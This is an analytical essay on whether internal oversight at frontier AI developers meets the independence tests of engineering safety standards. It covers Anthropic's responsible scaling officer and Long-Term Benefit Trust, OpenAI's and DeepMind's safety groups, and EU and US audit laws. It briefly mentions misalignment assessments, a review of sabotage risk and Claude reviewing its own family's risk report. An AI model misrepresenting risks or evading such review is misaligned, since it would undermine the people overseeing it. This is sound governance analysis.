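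These objections are serious when an audit is cheap and everyone treats it as conclusive. They are weaker when outsiders work with internal auditors, who can point them to the right systems and follow up afterwards. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing an internal liaison for the reviewer, and Brundage and colleagues regard auditing as a complement to a company's own safety work.

### What Europe requires

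The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter about testing than about the assurance role in Commitment 8. An appendix to its safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks, as well as testing it themselves.

Under the code, a signatory may skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. The second is when the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

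An in-house body doesn't satisfy the general rule, but it can be the only tester under either exception. The second exception matters more while qualified evaluators are scarce. Even when neither exception applies, outsiders only test the model, and the signatory judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Signing is also voluntary, and a developer can try to show in another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

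### What American states require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53*, approved on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The report must state how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the law doesn't require any such involvement, so a developer can comply with in-house oversight alone.

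The same goes for New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, describes the New York and California laws as imposing transparency, safety and reporting duties without a compulsory outside audit. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also rely on the company's own Safety and Security Committee.

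Illinois has gone further by requiring an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, finds the three states' laws very similar apart from the Illinois audit.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, each such company must hire an independent third party every year. Levi and colleagues set out the duties:

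- The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance.
- The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- The report must explain every departure from the act and recommend improvements.
- The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

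A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is a much smaller share. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, so a member of the public who distrusts an audit can't sue the developer under it.

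An in-house body can't perform the Illinois audit, but it can still do everything else, because the audit tests compliance and not whether a particular model is safe. The developer writes its own framework, judges each model against it and decides whether to release it, and the act lets it do so without waiting for the auditor. In the terms of ISO 26262, Illinois has made the audit compulsory and left the functional safety assessment to the company.

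The act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors found no accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI, so auditors and standards bodies have until 2028 to develop them.

California has meanwhile started to regulate the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The Illinois audits also begin on 1 January 2028, so a developer looking for its first auditor there may end up choosing from California's list.

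The criteria must cover several of the conditions that the engineering standards impose. A verification organisation must have enough technical expertise and be independent of the company it assesses in its management and operations. It may accept that company's money at market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. An in-house body could hardly qualify, but SB 813 states that no developer has to hire a verification organisation before developing or releasing a model, so a company can rely on its own staff without breaking the rules.

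Legislators removed the main incentive for developers to seek outside certification under SB 813. An earlier draft, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, although the injured person could still have rebutted the presumption. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive. This prevents a friendly certifier from giving developers a legal shield, but it also gives them less reason to volunteer for an audit.

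The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering from 1 January 2029. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with the audited company during the audit, or take on work where a financial or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An employee auditing his own employer would struggle to meet that test. Like SB 813, however, the law regulates auditors and doesn't require developers to use them.

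### What Washington has agreed

A presidential order of 2 June 2026 led to a voluntary framework under which the federal government reviews frontier models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates wrote to President Trump on 9 September asking him to publish the framework. Government reviewers are independent of the developer, but if their review is confidential, the public can't check it any better than the company's own review.

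On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An in-house body would meet only part of that. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, so a signatory that set up the committee but never hired the auditor would face no legal penalty. Trump has called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it.

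## Responsible scaling officers and internal safety groups: who they report to and what they decide

The in-house bodies closest to a release decision consist of managers and rank below the board. They see the evidence first, and they either approve the release or advise the person who does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the clearest example because the company publishes the officer's duties and the procedure for approving a risk assessment.

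In version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic lists six duties for the officer:

- proposing changes to the policy
- approving decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- checking that major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, are consistent with the policy
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it gets enough resources
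- receiving and dealing with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- deciding how to interpret and apply the policy

An engineer trained on IEC 61508 would see the responsible scaling officer as doing several jobs. The officer oversees the work and its resources, as a safety manager would, and approves deployments, which is release authority. The officer also judges whether the risk assessment is good enough, which is close to the assessor's job, and helps write the rules and decides what they mean.

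### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's released models and any internal models that could pose much greater risks than those in earlier reports.

Internal specialists assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and claims that need more evidence, and the specialists may revise it in response. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too, though the policy doesn't require this. The chief executive and the RSO then review the report and the comments, and make the final decision on the report and any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

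The colleagues' comments may be the most useful safeguard in this procedure, because directors and trustees receive them with the report and can see objections that the two approvers rejected. Anthropic also gives the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, who can complain if the published version leaves out something important. Until July, all staff with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was very sensitive.

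However, the directors and trustees learn this after the decision. A board can overrule its chief executive at any time, but stopping a plan that is already under way is harder than withholding approval.

The exception for arguments about other companies' models depends on Anthropic's reasons for going ahead. Suppose Anthropic finds that a new model gives real help to people making weapons, but two rivals already sell models that give just as much. If this comparison plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic instead argues that its safeguards keep the risk low, the chief executive and the RSO can approve the report alone.

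Someone therefore has to decide which kind of argument the report relies on. The policy doesn't assign this decision to the board or the trust, and interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's duties. Two executives who want to avoid a board vote have a reason to emphasize the safeguards over the comparison with rivals.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026), an American delegate to the international committee on AI standards, expresses a similar concern from an investor's perspective. He regards the approval rules as substantive safeguards, but asks who ensures that the required approvals happen before the company proceeds, and how management, the board and the trust would settle a disagreement.

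The policy also has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. The natural reading is that both must agree, which would give the RSO a veto. But the policy doesn't specify who can appoint or remove the RSO, and the veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace the person who holds it.

Models also come into use between Risk Reports. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it must do so within 30 days of recognising this. The model may be in use throughout those 30 days, whereas IEC 61508 requires an assessment before the hazard is present. That deadline applies to publication, though, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has a section on a separate review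 before internal deployment.

The August report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the report's assessment of misalignment, meaning a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend. Claude may well catch mistakes, but it adds no independence because it belongs to the family of models under assessment.

### From fixed requirements to judgement

The commitments the RSO has to enforce have changed a great deal. In version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy grouped these technical and operational safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate measures in place before a model reached the next level.

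An officer working under those rules could ask fairly factual questions, such as whether the model had reached the threshold and whether the required safeguards were in place. If they weren't, the officer could point to a written promise.

Version 3.0 removed that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under the recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that its models won't contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic no longer lists the safeguards that future models will need, because it found such lists too rigid.

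Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model capable of automating AI research, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It can also stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether it is in this situation and will have to use its best judgement.

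These changes give the RSO more discretion but less support, because an officer who wants to stop a release must now persuade the chief executive that an argument is too weak, which is harder than showing that a required safeguard is missing. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the new policy depends on trusting the company, because the company can change it at any time. He still thinks some of the most important parts are the points where the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can block a major advance. However, the policy guarantees the board and the trust a vote only when the comparison with competitors plays a major role.

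Smaller updates followed, none of which restored the old promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it may pause even when the policy doesn't require it to, and later that month it gave the trust a larger role in outside review of Risk Reports.

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer (RSO) also took part in removing the company's promise to pause dangerous AI development. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic had named as RSO in 2024, defended the change to *Time*. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, he said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". He may be right, but an assessor under IEC 61508 cannot change the standard when competitors ignore it.

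An earlier episode gives some idea of how Anthropic handles its own lapses. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and published what it found, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on the page where it logs changes to the policy. The company had:

- finished one round of tests three days late
- changed a test of how well models work on their own, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first
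- left basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as having it reason step by step, out of some tests
- failed to design the tests in one area to show the safety margin that the policy called for

Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, since outsiders probably wouldn't have found out otherwise. But in three of the four cases it responded at least partly by changing the policy, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Each change may have been sensible. An outside assessor could have told the public whether they were, and checked Anthropic's claim that the risk was minimal.

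### Who has held the post

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, was RSO while he was also its chief technology officer. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that Kaplan, also a co-founder and the chief science officer, would succeed him. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes Kaplan as guiding the company's long-term research agenda and overseeing the development of its foundational models with other senior technical leaders. The chief science officer's place on thezvi's list suggests that the same person still held both jobs after the 2026 rewrite.

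The policy doesn't specify who the RSO reports to. Observer gives no reporting line for Kaplan, but it reports that McCandlish, now chief architect, answers to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. As chief science officer, Kaplan presumably answers to one of the Amodeis. Some executives may also answer to the RSO, since the policy promises that staff can report breaches to at least one executive who doesn't.

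An officer who is also a co-founder has the advantage of being much harder to intimidate than a compliance manager the chief executive recently hired. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October for its public share sale, a company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

Co-founders also have a lot to lose from a delayed release. Anthropic bars outside reviewers of its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone who works there. As an employee and co-founder, the RSO would be very unlikely to meet those conditions.

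On the four conditions from the engineering standards, the result is mixed:

- **Separate management:** the RSO fails. One person oversees model development and also judges the risk assessment.
- **Separate resources:** the RSO passes in part. The officer oversees whether safety work gets enough resources, which is more than most assessors can do, but the same executive's research needs staff and computing power too.
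- **Separate release authority:** the RSO fails, because two executives responsible for building the models can approve their release.
- **Competence:** the RSO passes easily. Few people anywhere understand these models as well as Kaplan does.

A responsible scaling officer (RSO) who also leads model development doesn't meet even the lowest level of independence in IEC 61508, which requires an independent person. Specialists write the report and the RSO reviews it, so the nearest match in ISO 26262 is level I1, which requires someone other than the author.

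Most of this comes from how Anthropic has filled the post, and the company could fix it without hiring an outside firm. It could appoint an RSO who has no part in building models and who reports to the board's safety and risk committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters story in The Standard, names the committee's members as Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. An RSO appointed this way would meet the first condition, though the chief executive would still share the decision on release.

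### Reporting a breach of the policy

Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, with options including the RSO and at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. If a report is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any confirmed problem, record its findings and protect the person who reported it. In February 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

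The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not confirm, so the executives who investigate a complaint can't keep it from the directors by deciding it has no basis. If a confirmed breach involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

The rule for complaints about the RSO has a weakness: a complaint could go to a director who works with the RSO every day, because Anthropic's directors include its chief executive and its president, who also chairs the board. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO. Naming a director from outside management to receive both kinds of complaint would solve most of these problems.

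The yearly third-party review of procedures would catch only some failures. The reviewer could find, for instance, that the chief executive and the RSO approved a Risk Report without seeing the internal comments, but would not assess whether they were wrong to dismiss comments they had seen.

### Safety groups at other developers

OpenAI separates advice from approval more clearly than Anthropic does. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

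The group only makes recommendations, so its position is closer than the RSO's to that of an IEC 61508 assessor. But OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and can reject its advice. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 reportedly doesn't mention the group. If so, readers can't tell from it whether anyone must consult the group before a release.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework names three bodies that might review the plan for a model approaching a dangerous level of ability: DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, has led the AGI Safety Council. The Google council is the most relevant to independence because it belongs to the parent company, not the laboratory. But the framework gives these bodies as examples,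 so an outsider can't tell which of them reviewed a particular model.

Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve major releases. Having members from both companies could have made it more independent than a body inside either one, but Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI and was building products on its models. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* that Microsoft had, without the board's approval, tested a version of Bing in India that used an unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

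| Body | Separate management | Separate resources | Separate release authority | Competence | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Partly: leadership appoints the members | No: leadership controls them | Partly: the group advises, but the chief executive can reject its advice | Strong | Independent person; I2 at best |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Partly: Google's council is outside the laboratory | Unclear | Partly: a council reviews the plan | Strong | Independent person; independent department for Google's council |
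| Deployment Safety Board | Yes for members from Microsoft, no for those from OpenAI | Partly: Microsoft's members didn't depend on OpenAI | On paper, but Microsoft bypassed it | Probably strong | Independent organisation in form, with a commercial interest in the release |

These grades are generous because they are based on the assumption that no group member worked on what the group reviewed. An internal safety leader who designed a model's safeguards would not count as independent when the group reviewed those safeguards.

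Meta and xAI disclosed too little to judge how independent their internal oversight is. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta described a leadership team that could ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve a release, but it didn't explain how independent that team was from the people who built the model. In its framework of August 2025, xAI planned to make named people responsible for managing particular risks, but not for assessing them.

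### Whether the person who approves a release can also assess it

Anthropic's Risk Report combines the assessment and the release decision, which the engineering standards keep separate. The report estimates the risk and explains whether the benefits justify it, and the same two executives approve both. An assessor under IEC 61508 would judge only whether the system was safe enough and leave any weighing of benefits to the company.

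The people who want the release can make their own decision easier by making the risk look smaller. A low estimate lets them avoid having to find larger benefits, delay the model or, if the case relies on comparison with competitors, ask the board and the trust to vote. This can happen without anyone lying, because estimates of what a new model might do are uncertain enough that two honest experts can disagree widely. The approvers also have to defend the release later, which gives them a reason to play down evidence that the first estimate was wrong.

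There is a serious case for giving the officer the power to approve releases. A chief executive can ignore an adviser's report, but one who needs the officer's signature has to deal with the officer's doubts before the release. Teams are also likely to raise problems earlier with someone who can hold up their release than with someone who only comments on it. If a release goes badly, the public knows who approved it, which is harder to establish when a committee gave non-binding advice.

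This argument is convincing against purely advisory bodies, and it applies to OpenAI's group. But, as with a board committee's veto, it supports only the power to refuse. The RSO could hold that power without running model development, and someone else could judge the evidence first. The officer would then be less close to the technical work, and few people have the right knowledge to fill the extra post. Those drawbacks seem modest compared with having the same executive build the model, judge its risks and approve its release.

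Sharma suggests two measures that would make a refusal easier to sustain. Anyone who overrides a safeguard should have to record their name and reasons before the release. The company should also work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost, including computing bills, promises to customers and executives' pay. Otherwise, an RSO who refuses to sign will first hear those costs from colleagues who want to launch.

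## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: power over directors and power over safety decisions

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can together approve most of Anthropic's releases, but both work under a board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects most of the board's directors. The trustees don't work for Anthropic or own any of it, so they are further from the people who build the models than any other in-house body. But their main power is over who sits on the board, which affects decisions about particular models only indirectly.

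### Who the trustees are

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, under arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect new trustees, and under the published rules management has no vote. The short term lets trustees drop a colleague who does little, but it also means that a trustee who takes an unpopular position soon needs the others' votes again.

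Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the trust. Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve for eight years, has since joined. Anthropic expects him to contribute to its economic research as well as advise the board and the company's leaders. Under IEC 61508, an assessor must not take part in the work being assessed. Bernanke's dual role does little harm because economic research is far enough from model safety, but the same arrangement would be a problem for a trustee who was an expert on AI safeguards, who might later have to judge their own advice.

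The trustees' lack of a financial stake is an advantage. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each of the seven co-founders holds more than 240 million shares, including some options. At the price in Anthropic's November share sale, each holding is worth about $20 billion. A trustee may still receive a fee, and if Anthropic set that fee, it would tie the trustee to the company, though less strongly than an employee is tied. The fee would hardly sway a former central banker, but it might matter more to someone from a small research institute.

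### Five classes of share

Anthropic filed its registration statement for the share sale on 26 October 2026. It calls its governance structure "novel", and the structure has five classes of common stock, of which only one was for sale:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and most other shareholders | One per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
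| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters only | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders, which holds the single share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose | No |
| T | The trust, which holds the single share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

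The trust can't vote on ordinary shareholder proposals, and the founders can't vote on the trust's directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that adding their voting powers together would misrepresent the structure.

Each founder who remains at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. The seven founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic named Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The people who approve Risk Reports therefore help elect some of the directors who oversee them.

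### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. The trust kept its power, and The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust's share elects four of the seven directors.

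The way the other three seats are filled did change. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October holders of common stock elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, while investors with preferred stock elected Yasmin Razavi. Under the new structure the founders' 50.1% normally decides all three seats, so outside investors have lost the one seat they could fill by themselves.

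Investors who want quick returns now have less influence on the board, which should help safety. However, the influence went to people who run the company and build its models. The founders may well care more about catastrophic risk than the average shareholder does, but by the engineering standards they are less independent of the work than an investor would be.

The listing also made Anthropic subject to Nasdaq's governance rules, though it is partly exempt. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. According to The Standard, it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. Anthropic created the trust to be independent of management, but the trust's control of the board lets the company avoid a rule meant to keep management out of choosing directors. This probably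 matters most for the three seats that the trust doesn't control.

The board's safety and risk committee is in a better position. Its two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, both hold seats that belong to the trust, though loops had to infer this for Liddell by elimination. Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder and lead independent director, holds a third trust seat. All three are experienced executives or officials, and none became known for work in AI safety.

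Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. This is fair but only partly a criticism, because directors mostly choose executives and ask whether they have good evidence, which doesn't take a machine learning researcher. Narasimhan runs Novartis, a drug company that can't sell a new medicine until an outside regulator has judged the trial results, and that experience is useful on a safety committee. But two people without a technical background will depend heavily on whoever briefs them.

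### A majority of seats, but not always of directors

Under Anthropic's 2023 design, the trust would at first select one of five directors, then two and then three as the company reached time or fundraising milestones, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board later grew to seven seats, four of them for the trust.

The trust was slow to use those seats. By loops' count, its directors first outnumbered the others in April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan. Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur who held another of its seats, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. Its directors therefore held a majority of the board for about a month in the first three years or so.

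Anthropic's registration statement describes the trust's directors as a majority of the *authorized* members of the board, meaning a majority of seats, including vacant ones. With one trust seat empty, the board has three directors from the trust and three others. Under the rules before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. A vote to dismiss him would presumably be such a conflict, but the motion would still fail if tied. While the seat is vacant, the trust's directors can't pass anything if the other three oppose them.

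Even with all seven board seats filled, directors chosen by the trust have a majority of only one, so management wins if one of them sides with it. The trustees can't tell these directors how to vote, because directors owe their duties to the company.

The trustees can fill the vacancy without anyone's permission, so the delay is their failure rather than a weakness in the charter. They had good reason to hurry, because Anthropic was preparing one of the largest share sales in history.

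### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have worried for years that the trust might lose its power when it needed it. The earlier essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms Anthropic hadn't published, and that Anthropic hadn't shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

Anthropic has now told investors, in a registration statement that exposes it to lawsuits if it misleads them, that the trust can elect and remove most directors. The company's charter before the listing also had no provision for shareholders to override the trust on their own. Converting the trust's special share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several share classes.

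loops therefore reasons that any way of ending the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October. Nor was a separate voting agreement, which might oblige the trust to choose directors in certain ways. He expected that the listing might bring both documents out, and argued that Anthropic should publish them immediately. He is right about that. Outsiders can't judge how independent the trustees are without knowing what they have promised to do and who can remove them.

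Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the co-founders overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. They would probably do this through the employees' Class E shares, which vote on certain specified protections. If he is right, the trust's control of the board is conditional. For example, if the trustees replaced two directors to force out the chief executive, the outcome could depend on whether Anthropic's staff supported the trust or the founders, because the chief executive and the other founders already control 50.1% of the general vote.

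One argument for a safeguard of this kind is that five people with an unbreakable hold on a company worth around $2 trillion on its first day of trading could do great damage through bad judgement. The trustees choose one another and answer to nobody outside the trust. Anthropic says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The need for employees' agreement also restrains the founders, and many employees joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI.

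OpenAI's employees helped to undo the dismissal of Sam Altman, which is a discouraging precedent. Anthropic's employees also have a large financial interest, and those who aren't founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. A trust that needs their support to win a fight with management has less power than its shares formally give it. An override that also required the agreement of someone with no shares, such as a court or a public official, would protect against a bad trust without giving the decision to the people the trust oversees.

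The balance of power will shift if most of the founders leave. Their Class F share would disappear, and the board would divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a company harder to take over. Mowshowitz thinks the trust would then effectively run Anthropic. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission obtains the trust's share. In that case, the charter would still require directors to follow the public benefit provisions.

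### From a doubtful model to a decision

The trust's power over directors gives it only indirect influence on safety decisions. Popular AI notes that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can elect directors who might dismiss the chief executive but can't dismiss him itself.

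Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that gives some help to people planning cyberattacks. The chief executive and the RSO approve a Risk Report that relies on the model's safeguards, so the trust has no vote. The trustees then receive the report along with comments from staff, and several of these say the tests of the safeguards were too easy. The trustees have four options:

1. They can advise the board and the executives to hold the model back. The executives are free to disagree.
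2. They can ask for an outside review of the report. That takes time, and nothing obliges Anthropic to stop using the model while the review goes on.
3. They can raise the matter with the directors they elected, who could propose that the board overrule the executives. All four would have to agree if the other three objected.
4. They can remove directors who refuse and elect others, who then have to learn the facts and vote.

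Each step is slower than the one before, and the model could be in public use throughout. Trustees would save the fourth step, removing directors, for an emergency. Removing them over a disputed test would cause a crisis at a listed company, and reasonable trustees might decide that no single release justified that.

The exception is a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. The trust and the board must both approve such a report, so the trust can block it by refusing.

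Until Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the trustees received the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before the model was released. The current policy commits executives only to sending the Risk Report and their decision promptly. The trust is also entitled to advance notice of certain major actions, and loops gives as examples a transfer of a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the company's shares. An ordinary product launch does not seem to qualify. Restoring notice before release would be a small burden on Anthropic and would let the trustees object while they could still influence the decision.

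### Choosing and calling in outside reviewers

The trust's most useful safety power may be its role in external review. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it approves the reviewers and can request a review of a Risk Report at any time, even when the narrow conditions that require Anthropic to commission one have not been met. This makes the trust the only in-house body at Anthropic that can bring in an outside reviewer against the executives' wishes.

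In a small field, the ban on reviewers with close personal relationships at Anthropic probably excludes more people than the ban on financial interests. The listing will complicate the financial rule. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, and anyone with an ordinary index fund would then own a little of the company. The same problem affects the trustees, whom Anthropic describes as financially disinterested. A written exemption for small holdings through broad funds would be sensible, because it would avoid case-by-case decisions.

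So far, external review has been narrow. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage analysis covered one type of risk and relied mainly on the company's own answers. It was closer to a check of the reasoning than to a functional safety assessment. Nobody has publicly reported the trust itself requesting a review.

Using the power once, on a report that raised no special alarm, would be worthwhile even if the reviewers found nothing. An early request would give an outside organisation some of the experience that Anthropic finds lacking among such reviewers, and would show executives that these requests are routine, not accusations.

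### Whether the trust has ever opposed management

There is no public case of the trust blocking or reversing a decision by Anthropic's executives. Its most important recent opportunity to do so came in February 2026, when the board had to consult it before dropping the company's promise to pause. Outsiders cannot tell whether the trustees supported the change, argued against it or negotiated improvements.

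The trust's public silence is weak evidence for or against its effectiveness. Good trustees might settle most disagreements in private, and a board that knows the trust can replace directors may avoid provoking it, but a passive trust would leave the same public record. The trust could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its advice on each Risk Report, even in a few sentences with sensitive details removed.

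Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei as promising on the day of the listing that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary", and would not bend to business or political pressure. Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as a weaker commitment, in which Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own but treats the rest of its proposal to slow the frontier as something the whole industry must do together. If the company broke Amodei's promise, the trust would be the natural body to object, but its only binding remedy would be to change the board.

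Anthropic could afford to delay a model by some months, though the delay would hurt. It has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, but only $69.8 billion of that falls due within 12 months. At the end of September, before the share sale, the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments.

### A body that elects directors is not an assessor

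The trust meets the test of separate management more clearly than any other in-house body at Anthropic, although the unpublished terms or joint action by the founders and employees could weaken that separation. It does much worse on separate resources, because the trustees have other careers and mostly see the evidence that Anthropic chooses to put in its reports. Their right to request an outside review partly makes up for this.

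The trust partly meets the standard for release authority. It has no role in building models, and it can refuse approval when a Risk Report relies on the comparison with competitors, but in other cases the executives can go ahead without it. The trustees are well qualified to judge whether a director is honest and capable, but five part-time people, whatever their backgrounds, can't check a frontier model's test results themselves.

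An assessor under IEC 61508 judges a particular system before it goes into use. The trust does something like this only when its approval of a Risk Report is required, and even then it judges an argument that the executives have already accepted. Otherwise it is more like the shareholders of an ordinary company, who elect the board and rely on others to examine the accounts. The trust is therefore not an independent assessor, however independent its trustees are.

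The trust could still decide who is independent enough to assess Anthropic's models, a question the engineering standards leave open. It already approves the reviewers of Risk Reports, so it could choose Anthropic's assessors for every major model and receive their findings directly, including those of the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised to admit. Managers would then no longer decide who examines their work or how much of the findings the board sees.

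The trust would need at least one or two full-time technical staff of its own who hold no Anthropic shares and whom the company could not dismiss. It would also need to keep its board seats filled, because an assessor's rejection is only advisory unless enough directors are willing to act on it.

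## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee: the veto and how it has been used

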